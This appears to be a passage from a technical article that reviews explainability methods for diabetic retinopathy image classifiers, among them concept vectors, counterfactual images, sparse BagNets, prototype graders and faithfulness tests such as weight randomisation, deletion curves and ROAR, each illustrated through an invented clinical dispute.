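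This is close to the dispute in the invented case, and it shows how a doctor's objection could become specific enough for a developer to act on. But the score explains less of the error than it seems to. A high score for grade 1 means that the HMA direction raises the *grade 1* logit. The classifier chooses grade 2 only if the grade 2 logit is even higher, which the score does not measure. A developer would want the derivative of the difference between the two logits.

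A derivative also measures how sensitive the score is to a sign, whether or not the classifier has found that sign in the photograph. A positive value for the patient's left eye would mean that more haemorrhage-like activations would raise the score. An engineer can get some idea of whether the classifier has found a haemorrhage by checking which side of the boundary the photograph's activations fall on. If they fall on the haemorrhage side and the derivative is positive, the classifier may well be treating the dot as a haemorrhage.

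### The comparison of 2024

Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, repeated the exercise with public data and six signs: microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates, soft exudates, IRMA and new vessels. For each sign they used 45 photographs that showed it and 20 different sets of 45 that did not, and they balanced the other lesions between the sets. Balancing matters because a concept vector encodes whatever separates the two sets. When Kim and colleagues used a vector for "CEO" to rank striped images, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits.

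The concept rankings mostly agreed with the grading scale, with microaneurysms first for grade 1 and new vessels first for grade 4. For grade 2, however, IRMA ranked highest, although it is mainly a sign of grade 3. Storås and Sundgaard checked the photographs and found that several labelled grade 2 did contain IRMA. The classifier may therefore have learned this association from its labels, and some of those reference grades may be wrong.

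Only one dataset, FGADR, had the rarer signs, IRMA and new vessels, marked. Only 49 of its photographs contained new vessels, so the 45 examples were nearly all that were available. Cropping the example photographs to the area around the lesions made no significant difference. Whole photographs may therefore be good enough, but the crops had to be at least 520 pixels wide, so they removed very little from small photographs.

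Storås and Sundgaard compared TCAV with a concept bottleneck model, which builds the signs into the classifier. A network predicts whether each sign is present, and a simple formula (logistic regression) computes the grade from those predictions alone. Training it requires photographs with both a grade and marked signs, and such photographs are scarce. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of each grade's accuracy.

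| Classifier | Accuracy, mixed test set | Balanced accuracy, mixed | Accuracy, FGADR | Balanced accuracy, FGADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, explained with TCAV | 81.2% | 62.3% | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Bottleneck with four signs | 71.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 51.7% |
| Bottleneck with six signs | 24.8% | 39.9% | 55.0% | 56.0% |

The six-sign version, trained only on FGADR, worked on that dataset but failed on the mixed photographs. Its attraction is that a doctor can correct it. In one example, the network missed the new vessels in a grade 4 eye and returned grade 3. When Storås and Sundgaard changed that sign to "present", the formula returned grade 4.

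Corrections helped less across the whole test set. Correcting every wrongly predicted sign raised balanced accuracy on FGADR from 56.0% to 59.0% but lowered plain accuracy from 55.0% to 54.0%, so some eyes had evidently received the right grade because of a wrong sign. Balanced accuracy reached 69.4% only when corrections were limited to photographs the model had misgraded, which a clinic cannot identify without already knowing the correct grade. A list of signs marked present or absent also cannot record the number of haemorrhages in each quadrant, which the international scale uses for grade 3.

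Neither method can detect a cue that nobody has thought to name. In the invented case, an engineer who suspected the bright rim could collect photographs with and without it and test whether it affects the prediction. Testing only the six listed clinical signs would miss it.

### Altering the photograph until the prediction changes

A counterfactual image is a version of the photograph changed just enough to alter the prediction. The ophthalmologist can look for differences between it and the original. In the invented case, the ophthalmologist might ask for a version of the left-eye photograph that the classifier would not refer.

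The obvious way to alter the image is to follow the gradient, changing each pixel in the direction that lowers the classifier's score. With an ordinary classifier, this produces an adversarial example, a photograph whose changes reverse the prediction but are too faint to see. The example shows how the classifier behaves, but it gives a doctor no visible change to examine.

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, added a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. They trained theirs on fundus photographs, most of them from EyePACS. To alter a photograph, their program covers it with noise up to the halfway point of the usual 1,000 steps, so that the main vessels and the optic disc partly survive. It then removes the noise again, and at every step it nudges the image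 towards the desired class. An earlier version of the study, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023), *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, gives the formula for the nudge, which the program scales at each step:

nudge = λ_c × c/‖c‖ − λ_d × d/‖d‖

The vector c points in the direction that raises the classifier's log-probability for the desired class, and d points away from the original photograph. Dividing each vector by its length makes the settings λ_c and λ_d comparable across photographs. The diffusion model keeps the image looking like a retina, the c term changes the prediction, and the d term keeps the image close to the original photograph.

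When Ilanchezian and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to guide the changes that made an image of a healthy eye look diseased, the lesions were hardly noticeable. They therefore trained a second, adversarially robust classifier, one trained to resist such faint changes. Its gradients produced clear haemorrhages and microaneurysms, but its balanced accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 80.7% for the ordinary classifier. They then combined the two, using the robust classifier's gradient direction but keeping it within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's.

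They tested the results on people twice. In the first test, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick out the generated image from sets that also contained two real ones. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The ophthalmologists succeeded 90.4% of the time with images from an older method that used no diffusion model. Healthy versions of diseased eyes were easier to spot than diseased versions of healthy ones, possibly because removing lesions smoothed the retina or left traces behind.

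In the second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated images for referable DR. They agreed with the intended class on 81% of the real images and 78% of the generated ones. With only 200 gradings, the confidence interval for the generated images is wide enough to include about 64%. The images were also favourably selected, because more than half of the participants in the first test had judged each one to be real. On the other hand, the real set included a few advanced cases, which are easier to grade, and the generated set had none.

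So the method can produce convincing lesions. Whether those lesions explain the classifier is a separate matter, and there are three reasons for caution.

- **The diffusion model contributes changes of its own.** It removed lesions from diseased eyes even when the ordinary classifier supplied the weak guidance, because it had learned what healthy retinas look like. A haemorrhage may disappear from the altered image without having mattered to the score.
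- The robust classifier is a different network. If the ordinary classifier relies on a texture too fine to see, the combined method may still draw a haemorrhage, because that is what the robust one responds to.
- "Just enough" depends on a setting. With λ_d at 0.7 or 0.5, a healthy eye acquired a few small lesions. At 0.3 it acquired more and sharper ones, and at 0.2 the program added large bright lesions and altered the vessels too. Almost all the images made at the three higher settings received the diseased label, so one photograph has several counterfactuals and the operator chooses among them.

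Ilanchezian and colleagues describe a related problem in earlier work that used a different kind of generator. The generator produced very realistic fundus images for a macular oedema classifier, but signs of the new class appeared in the images before the classifier's decision changed.

An altered image shows that the classifier responds to the changes taken together, because the score is different. An engineer can then copy the changes into the original photograph one at a time to see which ones change the score. This is practical for a disputed case, since computing takes a little over a minute per image. But the photographs in this study were only 224 pixels wide, so even the largest microaneurysm would span about two pixels. A single disputed red dot is therefore at the limit of what such an image can show.

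A generator can also turn the comparison into a map. *Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis based on Biomarker Activation Map* (*Biomarker Activation Map* (2022)) does this for OCT angiograms, which are scans of blood flow in the retina. The generator produces a version of the scan that the classifier should call non-referable, and the map shows the difference between the two. In the published example, the map highlights areas that have lost blood flow but not the centre of the macula, which normally has no vessels. An ordinary heat map could highlight the same areas, but it would not show what should have been there.

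### Written justifications

Vision-language models, which take an image and text and produce text, can write something that resembles the written reports doctors are used to. Khokhar, Gravino and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Explanations*, attached two such models to a DR grader trained on APTOS, a public set of 3,662 photographs. One was small and general-purpose, and the other had extra biomedical training.

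After the grader predicts a grade, the language model receives the photograph, the predicted grade and the probabilities of all five grades. The prompt instructs the model to write two to four sentences, describe only clearly visible findings, admit uncertainty, mention poor image quality and give no treatment advice. A second version of the prompt tells it to fill in a checklist, marking each type of lesion as present, absent or not clearly visible.

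Khokhar and colleagues scored the texts automatically in three ways:

| Score | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | The text with a stock description of the predicted grade, by similarity of meaning | Higher for the general model, 0.072 |
| CLIPScore | The text with the photograph, using a general-purpose image-and-text model | About 0.34 for both |
| Coverage | The text with a list of ten terms, such as "hemorrhage" and "macula" | Higher for the biomedical model, 0.700 |

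Coverage counts the terms that appear in a text without checking whether the statements containing them are true. One of the published texts, for an eye with no DR, lists six kinds of abnormality as absent. It contains seven of the ten terms, so it would score 0.7 despite describing no lesions. The prompt had listed the same six abnormalities, in the same order, as examples of clinical terms.

The BERTScore has a different weakness, which is that it compares each text with a description of the grade rather than of the individual photograph. APTOS contains no written reports, so Khokhar and colleagues wrote one reference description per grade. The description for grade 2 mentions multiple microaneurysms, dot-blot haemorrhages and scattered hard exudates. A text that recites the textbook definition of grade 2 will resemble this description, whatever the photograph shows. One of their examples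 nearly does this, stating that the AI predicted moderate DR and that microaneurysms and haemorrhages characterise the condition.

Even a perfect score would not show that the stated reason was the classifier's reason, because the language model receives the classifier's output but not the calculation behind it. Two classifiers might both give a photograph grade 2 with the same probabilities, one because of a haemorrhage and the other because of a notch left by the camera. The language model would receive identical input in both cases. Any difference between its two texts would be due to chance, so the text cannot reveal which classifier used the notch, though a heat map might.

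The text is a separate reading of the photograph by a model that has been given the prediction it is supposed to support. It can still be useful as a description. If the software in the invented case wrote that the left eye had several haemorrhages, the ophthalmologist could look for them and find that the sentence was false, but this would not help explain the classifier's score of 0.81.

Some of the published texts also contain mistakes that a doctor would notice. One describes microaneurysms as small leaks, though they are bulges in the vessel wall. Another ends with a call for urgent intervention, despite the standard instruction to leave treatment out. The classifier's grade could be right in both cases, so such errors are evidence of poor writing rather than poor grading.

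### The sparse BagNet

Apart from the concept bottleneck model, the methods so far try to explain an existing classifier. A developer can instead make the evidence part of the calculation by restricting how the classifier computes its score. The bottleneck model needs training photographs with marked signs, but other designs do not.

Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, did this with a network called a sparse BagNet. The photograph is 512 pixels wide. The network treats it as a large number of overlapping patches, each 33 by 33 pixels and 8 pixels from the next, which makes a grid of roughly 60 by 60. It processes each patch without any information from outside it and gives it a number, the local evidence for DR. The logit is simply the average:

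S = (1/N) × Σ_i e_i

Here e_i is the evidence from patch i and N is the number of patches. (The network also has a second map of evidence for "no DR", and compares the two averages to get the final probability.) The map of e_i values is itself the explanation, so no attribution method is needed. A patch with evidence of 90 in a grid of 3,600 patches adds exactly 90/3,600, or 0.025, to the logit.

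Left to itself, such a network could spread weak evidence over the whole retina, and the map would be accurate but useless. Djoumessi and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × Σ |e_i|

The sum runs over both maps. Every non-zero value adds to the loss, so the network learns to keep most patches near zero and to use large values only where they improve the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. A larger λ gives a cleaner map, but too large a λ reduces accuracy.

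The sparse BagNet was trained to separate grade 0 from grades 1 to 4. This is an earlier threshold than referable DR, so a positive result would not in itself be a reason to refer the patient. On 6,956 test photographs, the sparse BagNet was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 91.4% for an ordinary network trained in the same way. The gap was wider for eyes with DR, of which the sparse BagNet detected 70.9% and the ordinary network 76.5%, although the sparse BagNet raised slightly fewer false alarms.

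To find out what the evidence map highlights, three ophthalmologists marked lesions on 65 of the test photographs. The software drew patch-sized boxes around the places with the most evidence, up to twelve per photograph. Localisation precision, the share of boxes that contain a marked lesion, was 0.960 overall, 0.970 for moderate DR and 0.783 for mild DR.

The overall figure almost entirely reflects moderate disease, because the three numbers are consistent only if about one box in twenty came from a mild eye, even though 20 of the 65 photographs were mild. For an eye with at most one microaneurysm, like the one in the invented case, the relevant figure is 0.783, meaning that more than a fifth of the boxes in mild eyes contained nothing that any of the three ophthalmologists had marked.

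Precision also doesn't count the lesions that the boxes miss. Djoumessi and colleagues did not measure how many were missed, arguing that a doctor doesn't need a complete list. The boxes are also large compared with early lesions. On a 45-degree photograph, each box spans about 0.8 mm of retina, more than six times the width of the largest microaneurysm.

The results were still much better than those of heat maps made afterwards. On the same test set, the sparse BagNet's precision was 0.941, compared with 0.656 for Guided Backpropagation on the ordinary network. The gap was wider on five outside datasets with marked lesions, where the sparse BagNet's precision ranged from 0.656 to 0.965 and Guided Backpropagation's never exceeded 0.336. The sparse BagNet's lowest figure came from a dataset in which annotators had marked only microaneurysms and exudates, so a box around a haemorrhage would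 have counted as a mistake.

Two clinicians also looked at 30 photographs that the network had confidently but wrongly called diseased. The boxes typically contained real anomalies, such as microaneurysms or exudates, but too few or too slight for a diagnosis. For a doctor who disagrees with a prediction, this is a helpful kind of error, because the box leads straight to the mark in dispute. (Six ophthalmologists later graded photographs with these boxes in a reader study.)

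The design suits early DR because early lesions are small and separate. Djoumessi and colleagues warn that it may explain advanced disease poorly, since large lesions do not fit into a patch. The rules for severe DR also depend on how lesions and vessel changes are spread across the four quadrants, and averaging the patches loses that information.

*A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) adds attention layers, which let different parts of the image exchange information, to supply some of the missing context. The resulting network located lesions more precisely than the basic BagNet, but its guarantee is weaker because the evidence at one place can now depend on other parts of the image.

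### Grading from lesion prototypes

The sparse BagNet gives one number per patch and does not distinguish between types of lesion. In *Look at What Matters*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built a grader that comes closer to doing so, again without marked lesions in the training data. It uses prototypes, which are learned lists of numbers that each represent a recurring visual pattern. Fourteen of them represent lesions and sixteen represent background.

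The grader compares every location in the retina with all the prototypes for the same level of detail and divides the location among them according to similarity, so that the shares add up to 1. A location that looks like healthy retina goes mostly to background prototypes. For each lesion prototype k, the grader averages the shares at the 8 or 16 locations that match best. The result is a presence score x_k between 0 and 1. These fourteen scores are the only thing that the final step receives:

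z = α × Σ_k w_k x_k

P(grade > r) = σ(z − θ_r), for r = 0, 1, 2, 3

The weights w_k are positive, α is an overall scale, and σ turns a logit into a probability. The thresholds θ_0 to θ_3 separate the five grades. That makes 19 adjustable numbers, few enough to print on a page.

Suppose such a grader had produced the 0.81 in the invented case, with only three prototypes active and a threshold θ_1 of 1.05 between grades 1 and 2.

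| Prototype | α × w_k | x_k | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The total is z = 2.5, so the probability of grade 2 or above is σ(2.5 − 1.05) = 0.81. Prototype A contributes 80% of the total. Without it, z would be 0.5 and the probability would fall to 0.37. The ophthalmologist could check whether the locations that matched prototype A are lesions.

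The lesion prototypes get their meaning from the grades, because training pushes them not to respond to grade 0 photographs and to respond somewhere in photographs of grade 2 or above. Zhang and colleagues left grade 1 out of this rule because its microaneurysms may be too small for the network's grid, even in photographs 1,024 pixels wide. The prototypes therefore had the least guidance on grade 1 eyes, the kind in dispute in the invented case.

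The restriction did not reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth, repeating this until each dataset had been the test set once. The average QWK was 0.761, compared with 0.710 for an ordinary classifier on the same underlying network and 0.725 for the best competing method. When they replaced the 19-number formula with a small neural network that received the same fourteen scores, QWK dropped to 0.715, so the simple formula seems to have helped the grader generalize to unfamiliar cameras and patients.

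The prototypes also influence the grades in practice. When Zhang and colleagues set the presence scores to zero one after another, starting with the largest contributors, QWK fell to zero after seven of the fourteen. In one of their examples, a prototype that responds to clusters of hard exudates supplied 70% of the score. The prototypes matched marked lesions well on two datasets, but results were mixed on FGADR, where Grad-CAM maps of ordinary classifiers matched several types of lesion better, perhaps partly because FGADR's annotators drew much larger outlines around small lesions.

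### The right place and the wrong cue

The sparse BagNet's map is guaranteed by construction to show which locations affect the score, because the logit is the average of the map's values and each value depends on only one patch. The prototype grader's guarantee is somewhat weaker. Its fourteen scores account for the whole grade, but its underlying network is a transformer, so a response at one location can depend on its surroundings.

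Neither design controls which features of a patch produce the evidence. The network that scores the patches is as opaque as any other, and it learns from the same labels. If it has learned to rely on a camera notch, as in the earlier example, the map will highlight the notch, and a doctor can catch this reliance.

A cue inside the retina is harder to detect. Suppose one camera leaves faint compression marks around every dark spot, and this camera is used for the sicker patients. The network could learn to respond to the marks. Its boxes would then fall on haemorrhages, so localisation precision would be high and the ophthalmologist would agree with every box. But a patient with the same haemorrhages, photographed with a different camera, might get a low score. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of weakness in their grader, since an artificial marker placed inside the retina still influenced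 its grades.

A program can also show every step and still rely on a poor cue. *A Stage-Wise Explainable Pipeline for Arteriolar-to-Venular Ratio Estimation and Retinopathy Screening* (Karuppannan, V and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that measures the widths of the two largest arteries and veins near the optic disc and reports retinopathy if either artery is less than 0.67 times as wide as the matching vein. A doctor can inspect every measurement, and the program classified 29 of 30 test photographs correctly. But it doesn't check for lesions, and the width ratio is not part of the international scale. It would classify an eye with haemorrhages in all four quadrants as healthy if the ratio were normal, and its explanation would still accurately describe how it reached that result.

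The clinic in the invented case has an ordinary classifier with a heat map added afterwards, so someone first has to check that the map reflects the classifier and that the attribution method didn't cause the glow at the border. A sparse BagNet wouldn't need this check, because positive evidence at the border would be part of its score by definition. The developer could go straight to finding out what in those patches had produced it.

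## Checking that the explanation reflects the classifier

An engineer can check a heat map against the classifier without consulting a doctor, because the check only involves what the classifier does. It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least work, which is to scramble the classifier's weights and see whether the map changes. The engineer then blanks the areas ranked highest on the map and records the classifier's score, and finally recalculates the map using altered photographs and retrained copies of the classifier. A hospital with a closed commercial product can run only the tests that alter the photograph.

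### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the first layer, and made a new heat map of the same picture at each stage. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so a map that explains the trained network should look quite different afterwards. They used everyday photographs and pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.

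They compared the maps by eye and with several measures, including rank correlation, which compares how two maps order the pixels from highest to lowest value. Rank correlation is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Method | Effect of scrambling on the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost none | Fail |
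| Guided Backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM | Almost none | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, but the object stayed recognisable | Mixed |

In a slower version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the examples. These networks were no more accurate than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit. If a DR classifier trained on shuffled grades also produced maps highlighting haemorrhages, similar maps from the real classifier would not show that it had learned to connect haemorrhages with DR.

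The failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no classifier. In a fundus photograph, one of the sharpest edges is the border between the retina and the black surround. If the software in the invented case uses Guided Backpropagation, the map may highlight that border whatever the classifier has learned. The engineer can test this by scrambling every weight and computing the map again. If the border is still highlighted, the highlighting is not evidence that the classifier learned to use the border.

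### Disputes about the weight test

Integrated Gradients multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture remains visible in the map even when the gradients are random. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to an earlier version of the study in *A Note about*. They blamed the poor result on the comparison, because Adebayo and colleagues had ignored the signs of the attributions and had counted pixels that are black in both the picture and the baseline, which get zero attribution from any network. Nearly 80% of a typical digit picture is black, so the two maps agreed on most pixels automatically.

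The correlation dropped to 0 when the signs were kept, but settled at around 0.4 when the signs were ignored and the black pixels left out. Sundararajan and Taly got about the same value by multiplying the picture by random numbers. The same problem affects fundus photographs to a lesser degree. If the circular retina just fits inside a square frame, the black surround makes up about 21% of the pixels, so the engineer should keep the signs and compare the maps only inside the retina.

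Later work also disputes the verdict on Guided Backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that many test pictures show a single object in the middle. A trained network and a random one may both respond to that object because there is nothing else to respond to, and their maps will then match even if the method works. Yona and Greenfeld made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network on labels that depended on only one of them. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for this network and both objects for networks without this training, so it passed, as the plain gradient did.

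A fundus photograph contains vessels, an optic disc and perhaps lesions, so it may be more like the two-object pictures. The engineer should therefore run the test on the DR classifier itself instead of relying on published results. The extra rule in Guided Backpropagation is still a reason to distrust it. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test, every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to scrambling.

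Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. They prove that random noise scores close to the best possible on the test under a common similarity measure, because two unrelated noise patterns hardly resemble each other. Noisy gradient maps therefore have an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the network.

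They also show that scrambling the layers from the top down leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the early layers do not respond to a smooth patch of the picture, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave that patch dark before and after scrambling. This explains some of the similarity between the maps while the early layers are intact. The explanation is less convincing once every layer is random, when Adebayo and colleagues still saw no change in the Guided Backpropagation maps.

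A revised test avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) defines it as the relative rise in the map's complexity, C, when the whole network is random:

rise = (C_random − C_trained) / C_trained

If the complexity rises from 10 to 14, the score is 0.4. But Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, found that several scores of this kind were zero or very small for Grad-CAM at every stage of training, and concluded that these scores do not suit Grad-CAM.

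Passing the weight test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, and noise can pass too. If a method clearly fails the test on the clinic's own classifier, with the signs kept, that is a good reason not to use it to determine what the classifier relied on.

### Deletion curves

A map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong areas. To test the map's ranking, the engineer divides the photograph into patches, blanks the highest-ranked patch, and runs the classifier again. The engineer repeats this with the next-highest patch and so on, keeping the earlier patches blank. If the ranking is right, the score should fall quickly. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) develops this test.

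The fall means little without a comparison, because blanking any part of the retina may lower the score. The engineer therefore also blanks patches in random order, many times, and averages the results. Suppose this gives the following scores in the invented case:

| Patches blanked | Score, map's order | Score, random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
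| 3 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

After three patches, the score has fallen by 0.31 in the map's order and by 0.07 in random order. The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall across all the steps. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to this when there is one way of filling each patch:

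AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σ from k = 0 to L of [p(x) − p(x_k)]

Here x is the photograph, x_k is the photograph with the top k patches blanked, and L is the total number of patches blanked. For the map's order, AOPC is (0 + 0.13 + 0.24 + 0.31)/4 = 0.17. For random order, it is (0 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.07)/4 = 0.03. The gap of 0.14 is the evidence in favour of the map. Samek and colleagues use a stricter comparison, blanking the *lowest*-ranked patches first. The score should barely change at first, and the area between the score curves for the two orders measures how well the map separates important patches from unimportant ones.

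AOPC values from different photographs are hard to compare, because the same fall in the logit lowers some scores much more than others. A fall of 1.45 lowers a score of 0.81 to 0.50, but a score of 0.99 only to 0.96. A severely diseased eye can therefore have a low AOPC even if the map is right. The curve may also be flat at first in an eye with many haemorrhages that provide redundant evidence, so the engineer should keep blanking well beyond three patches there.

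In the invented case, the result shows that the score depends much more on the three highlighted patches than on three typical ones. It does not show which feature inside a patch was responsible. If one of the three patches lies on the border, the engineer should also test the effect of blanking only that patch, because the other two could account for the entire drop in the score.

(The same procedure can also rank patches by ophthalmologists' markings instead of by the heat map.)

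### Photographs the classifier has never met

The main objection to deletion, that the score may fall only because the altered picture is unlike the training pictures, also applies to occlusion. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, show how large this effect can be. They replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in everyday photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the photographs, but the original network could not use it.

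The random curve partly addresses this objection. If grey squares disrupted the classifier's prediction wherever they were placed, covering squares in random order would have lowered the score by more than 0.07 in the invented case. But a square that breaks the retina's round outline may create a more unusual input than one in the middle. It would be fairer to compare the border patch with random patches that are also on the border.

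A better way to fill the patches would make the altered photograph less strange. Binder and colleagues filled each patch from a blurred copy of the same image. Blurring a fundus photograph would remove a microaneurysm two pixels wide but leave a large haemorrhage as a dark smudge, so the test would underestimate the effect of large lesions.

The engineer can instead fill the patch with healthy retina, copied from elsewhere in the same eye or generated by a model such as Ilanchezian and colleagues' diffusion model. A copied region must match the surrounding colour and continue any vessel that crosses the patch, and a generative model may introduce other changes. To check whether the filling affects the score, the engineer can apply it to several lesion-free patches. If the score hardly changes there but falls when the disputed patch is filled, the drop is probably due to removing the patch's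 original content.

Guided Backpropagation does much better in the deletion test than in the weight test. Binder and colleagues found that it and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients when deleted patches were filled from the blurred copy. A method can therefore rank areas well on ordinary pictures even though its map barely changes when the weights do, perhaps because the object that decides the label also has the strongest edges.

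### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues propose a more thorough reply, called Remove and Retrain (ROAR). It has four steps:

1. Make a heat map for every photograph in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of each photograph, the pixels with the highest values, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training photographs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs. A larger drop means a better attribution method.

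The new network was trained on altered photographs, so their unfamiliarity should no longer lower its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them useful. They removed features in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put the useful ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and only the useful ones remained.

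On three large sets of photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than an edge detector or removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of several noisy copies of a photograph, did far better than random removal.

ROAR takes a lot of computation, since testing one attribution method at five levels of removal, with five runs each, requires training 25 networks. A variant called ROAD avoids 99% of the computation needed for retraining, according to *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023). ROAR also tests an attribution method across a whole dataset, so the ophthalmologist cannot use it to determine whether the map of this patient's left eye is right.

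More fundamentally, ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, whereas the doctor wants to know what the original one used. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on a camera notch, its heat maps correctly highlight the notch, and haemorrhages predict the label equally well. With the notch removed, the retrained network would learn to use the haemorrhages and be just as accurate. ROAR would then rate the maps as uninformative, even though they correctly showed what the original classifier used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone.

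In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show that a map can also score well without containing any information about the network. In their simplest example, a picture has two pixels and the label always equals the first. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest gets a perfect ROAR score, whichever pixel the network used. They then blurred real heat maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

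The shape of the removed area seems to explain much of this. Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs, without using the network to choose which pixels to remove. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels, and 28% when they removed a single random rectangle. Compact holes destroy more information than scattered ones, so a smooth Grad-CAM map might score better than a speckled gradient map for that reason alone. A good ROAR score therefore means more if the random comparison uses holes of a similar shape.

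### Seven methods on DR classifiers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Interpretability of Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnostic Models*, applied deletion to DR. They trained 16 networks to assign the five grades, four each from the VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and EfficientNet families, using 80% of a set of 1,717 photographs from six Chinese hospitals. From the same set they picked 25 photographs, five per grade, without stating whether the networks had trained on them. They explained the predictions with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and five other methods:

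- SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the photograph.
- SHAP gives each pixel its average contribution across many combinations of pixels.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a baseline image.
- Grad-CAM++ weights the gradients differently from Grad-CAM.
- ScoreCAM uses each feature map as a mask over the photograph and weights it by the score that results.

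For each map, the researchers masked the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 2% until the whole image was masked, recording the network's confidence in the original grade. The confidence curves for Grad-CAM++ and ScoreCAM fluctuated so erratically that the researchers left both methods out of the numerical results. For VGG16, masking the pixels that SHAP and SmoothGrad ranked highest even raised the confidence slightly at first.

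The published AOPC values are averages over the other five methods, so they compare networks and give no ranking of methods. These are the values for one network from each family:

| Network | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| ResNet50 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
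| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The AOPC values reported by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not support their conclusion that simple networks such as VGG are the easiest to explain. Averaged over all grades and all four networks in each family, AOPC is about 0.61 for VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, and 0.39 for EfficientNet. (These averages exclude one DenseNet121 value that appears to be a copying error, since its whole row repeats the row for another grade.) VGG came first because its maps were more concentrated and overlapped more with the lesions that ophthalmologists had marked. Concentration makes a map easier to read and overlap makes it more plausible, but neither shows that the map is faithful to the classifier.

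The study also has no curve for masking pixels at random, which makes even the high AOPC values hard to interpret. VGG16's AOPC of 0.91 on healthy eyes means that its average confidence in "no DR" after masking was at most 0.09, so its confidence must have dropped sharply early on. But a healthy retina has no lesions to mask. The network may have treated the masked pixels as abnormal, and masking random pixels might have had the same effect. The low values for EfficientNet-B1 are just as ambiguous, since they could come from poor maps, from a network whose confidence changes little under masking, or from low initial confidence.

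Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also pasted 5 to 13 haemorrhages, or 6 to 14 microaneurysms, onto photographs of healthy eyes. The highlighted areas shifted towards the lesions as they added more. The shift is encouraging, but they judged it by eye and made the maps with ScoreCAM, one of the two methods they had excluded for erratic deletion curves. Lesion overlap and deletion can evidently favour different methods, since Van Craenendonck and colleagues had found that Grad-CAM on VGG16 matched marked lesions best overall.

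### Repeating the calculation

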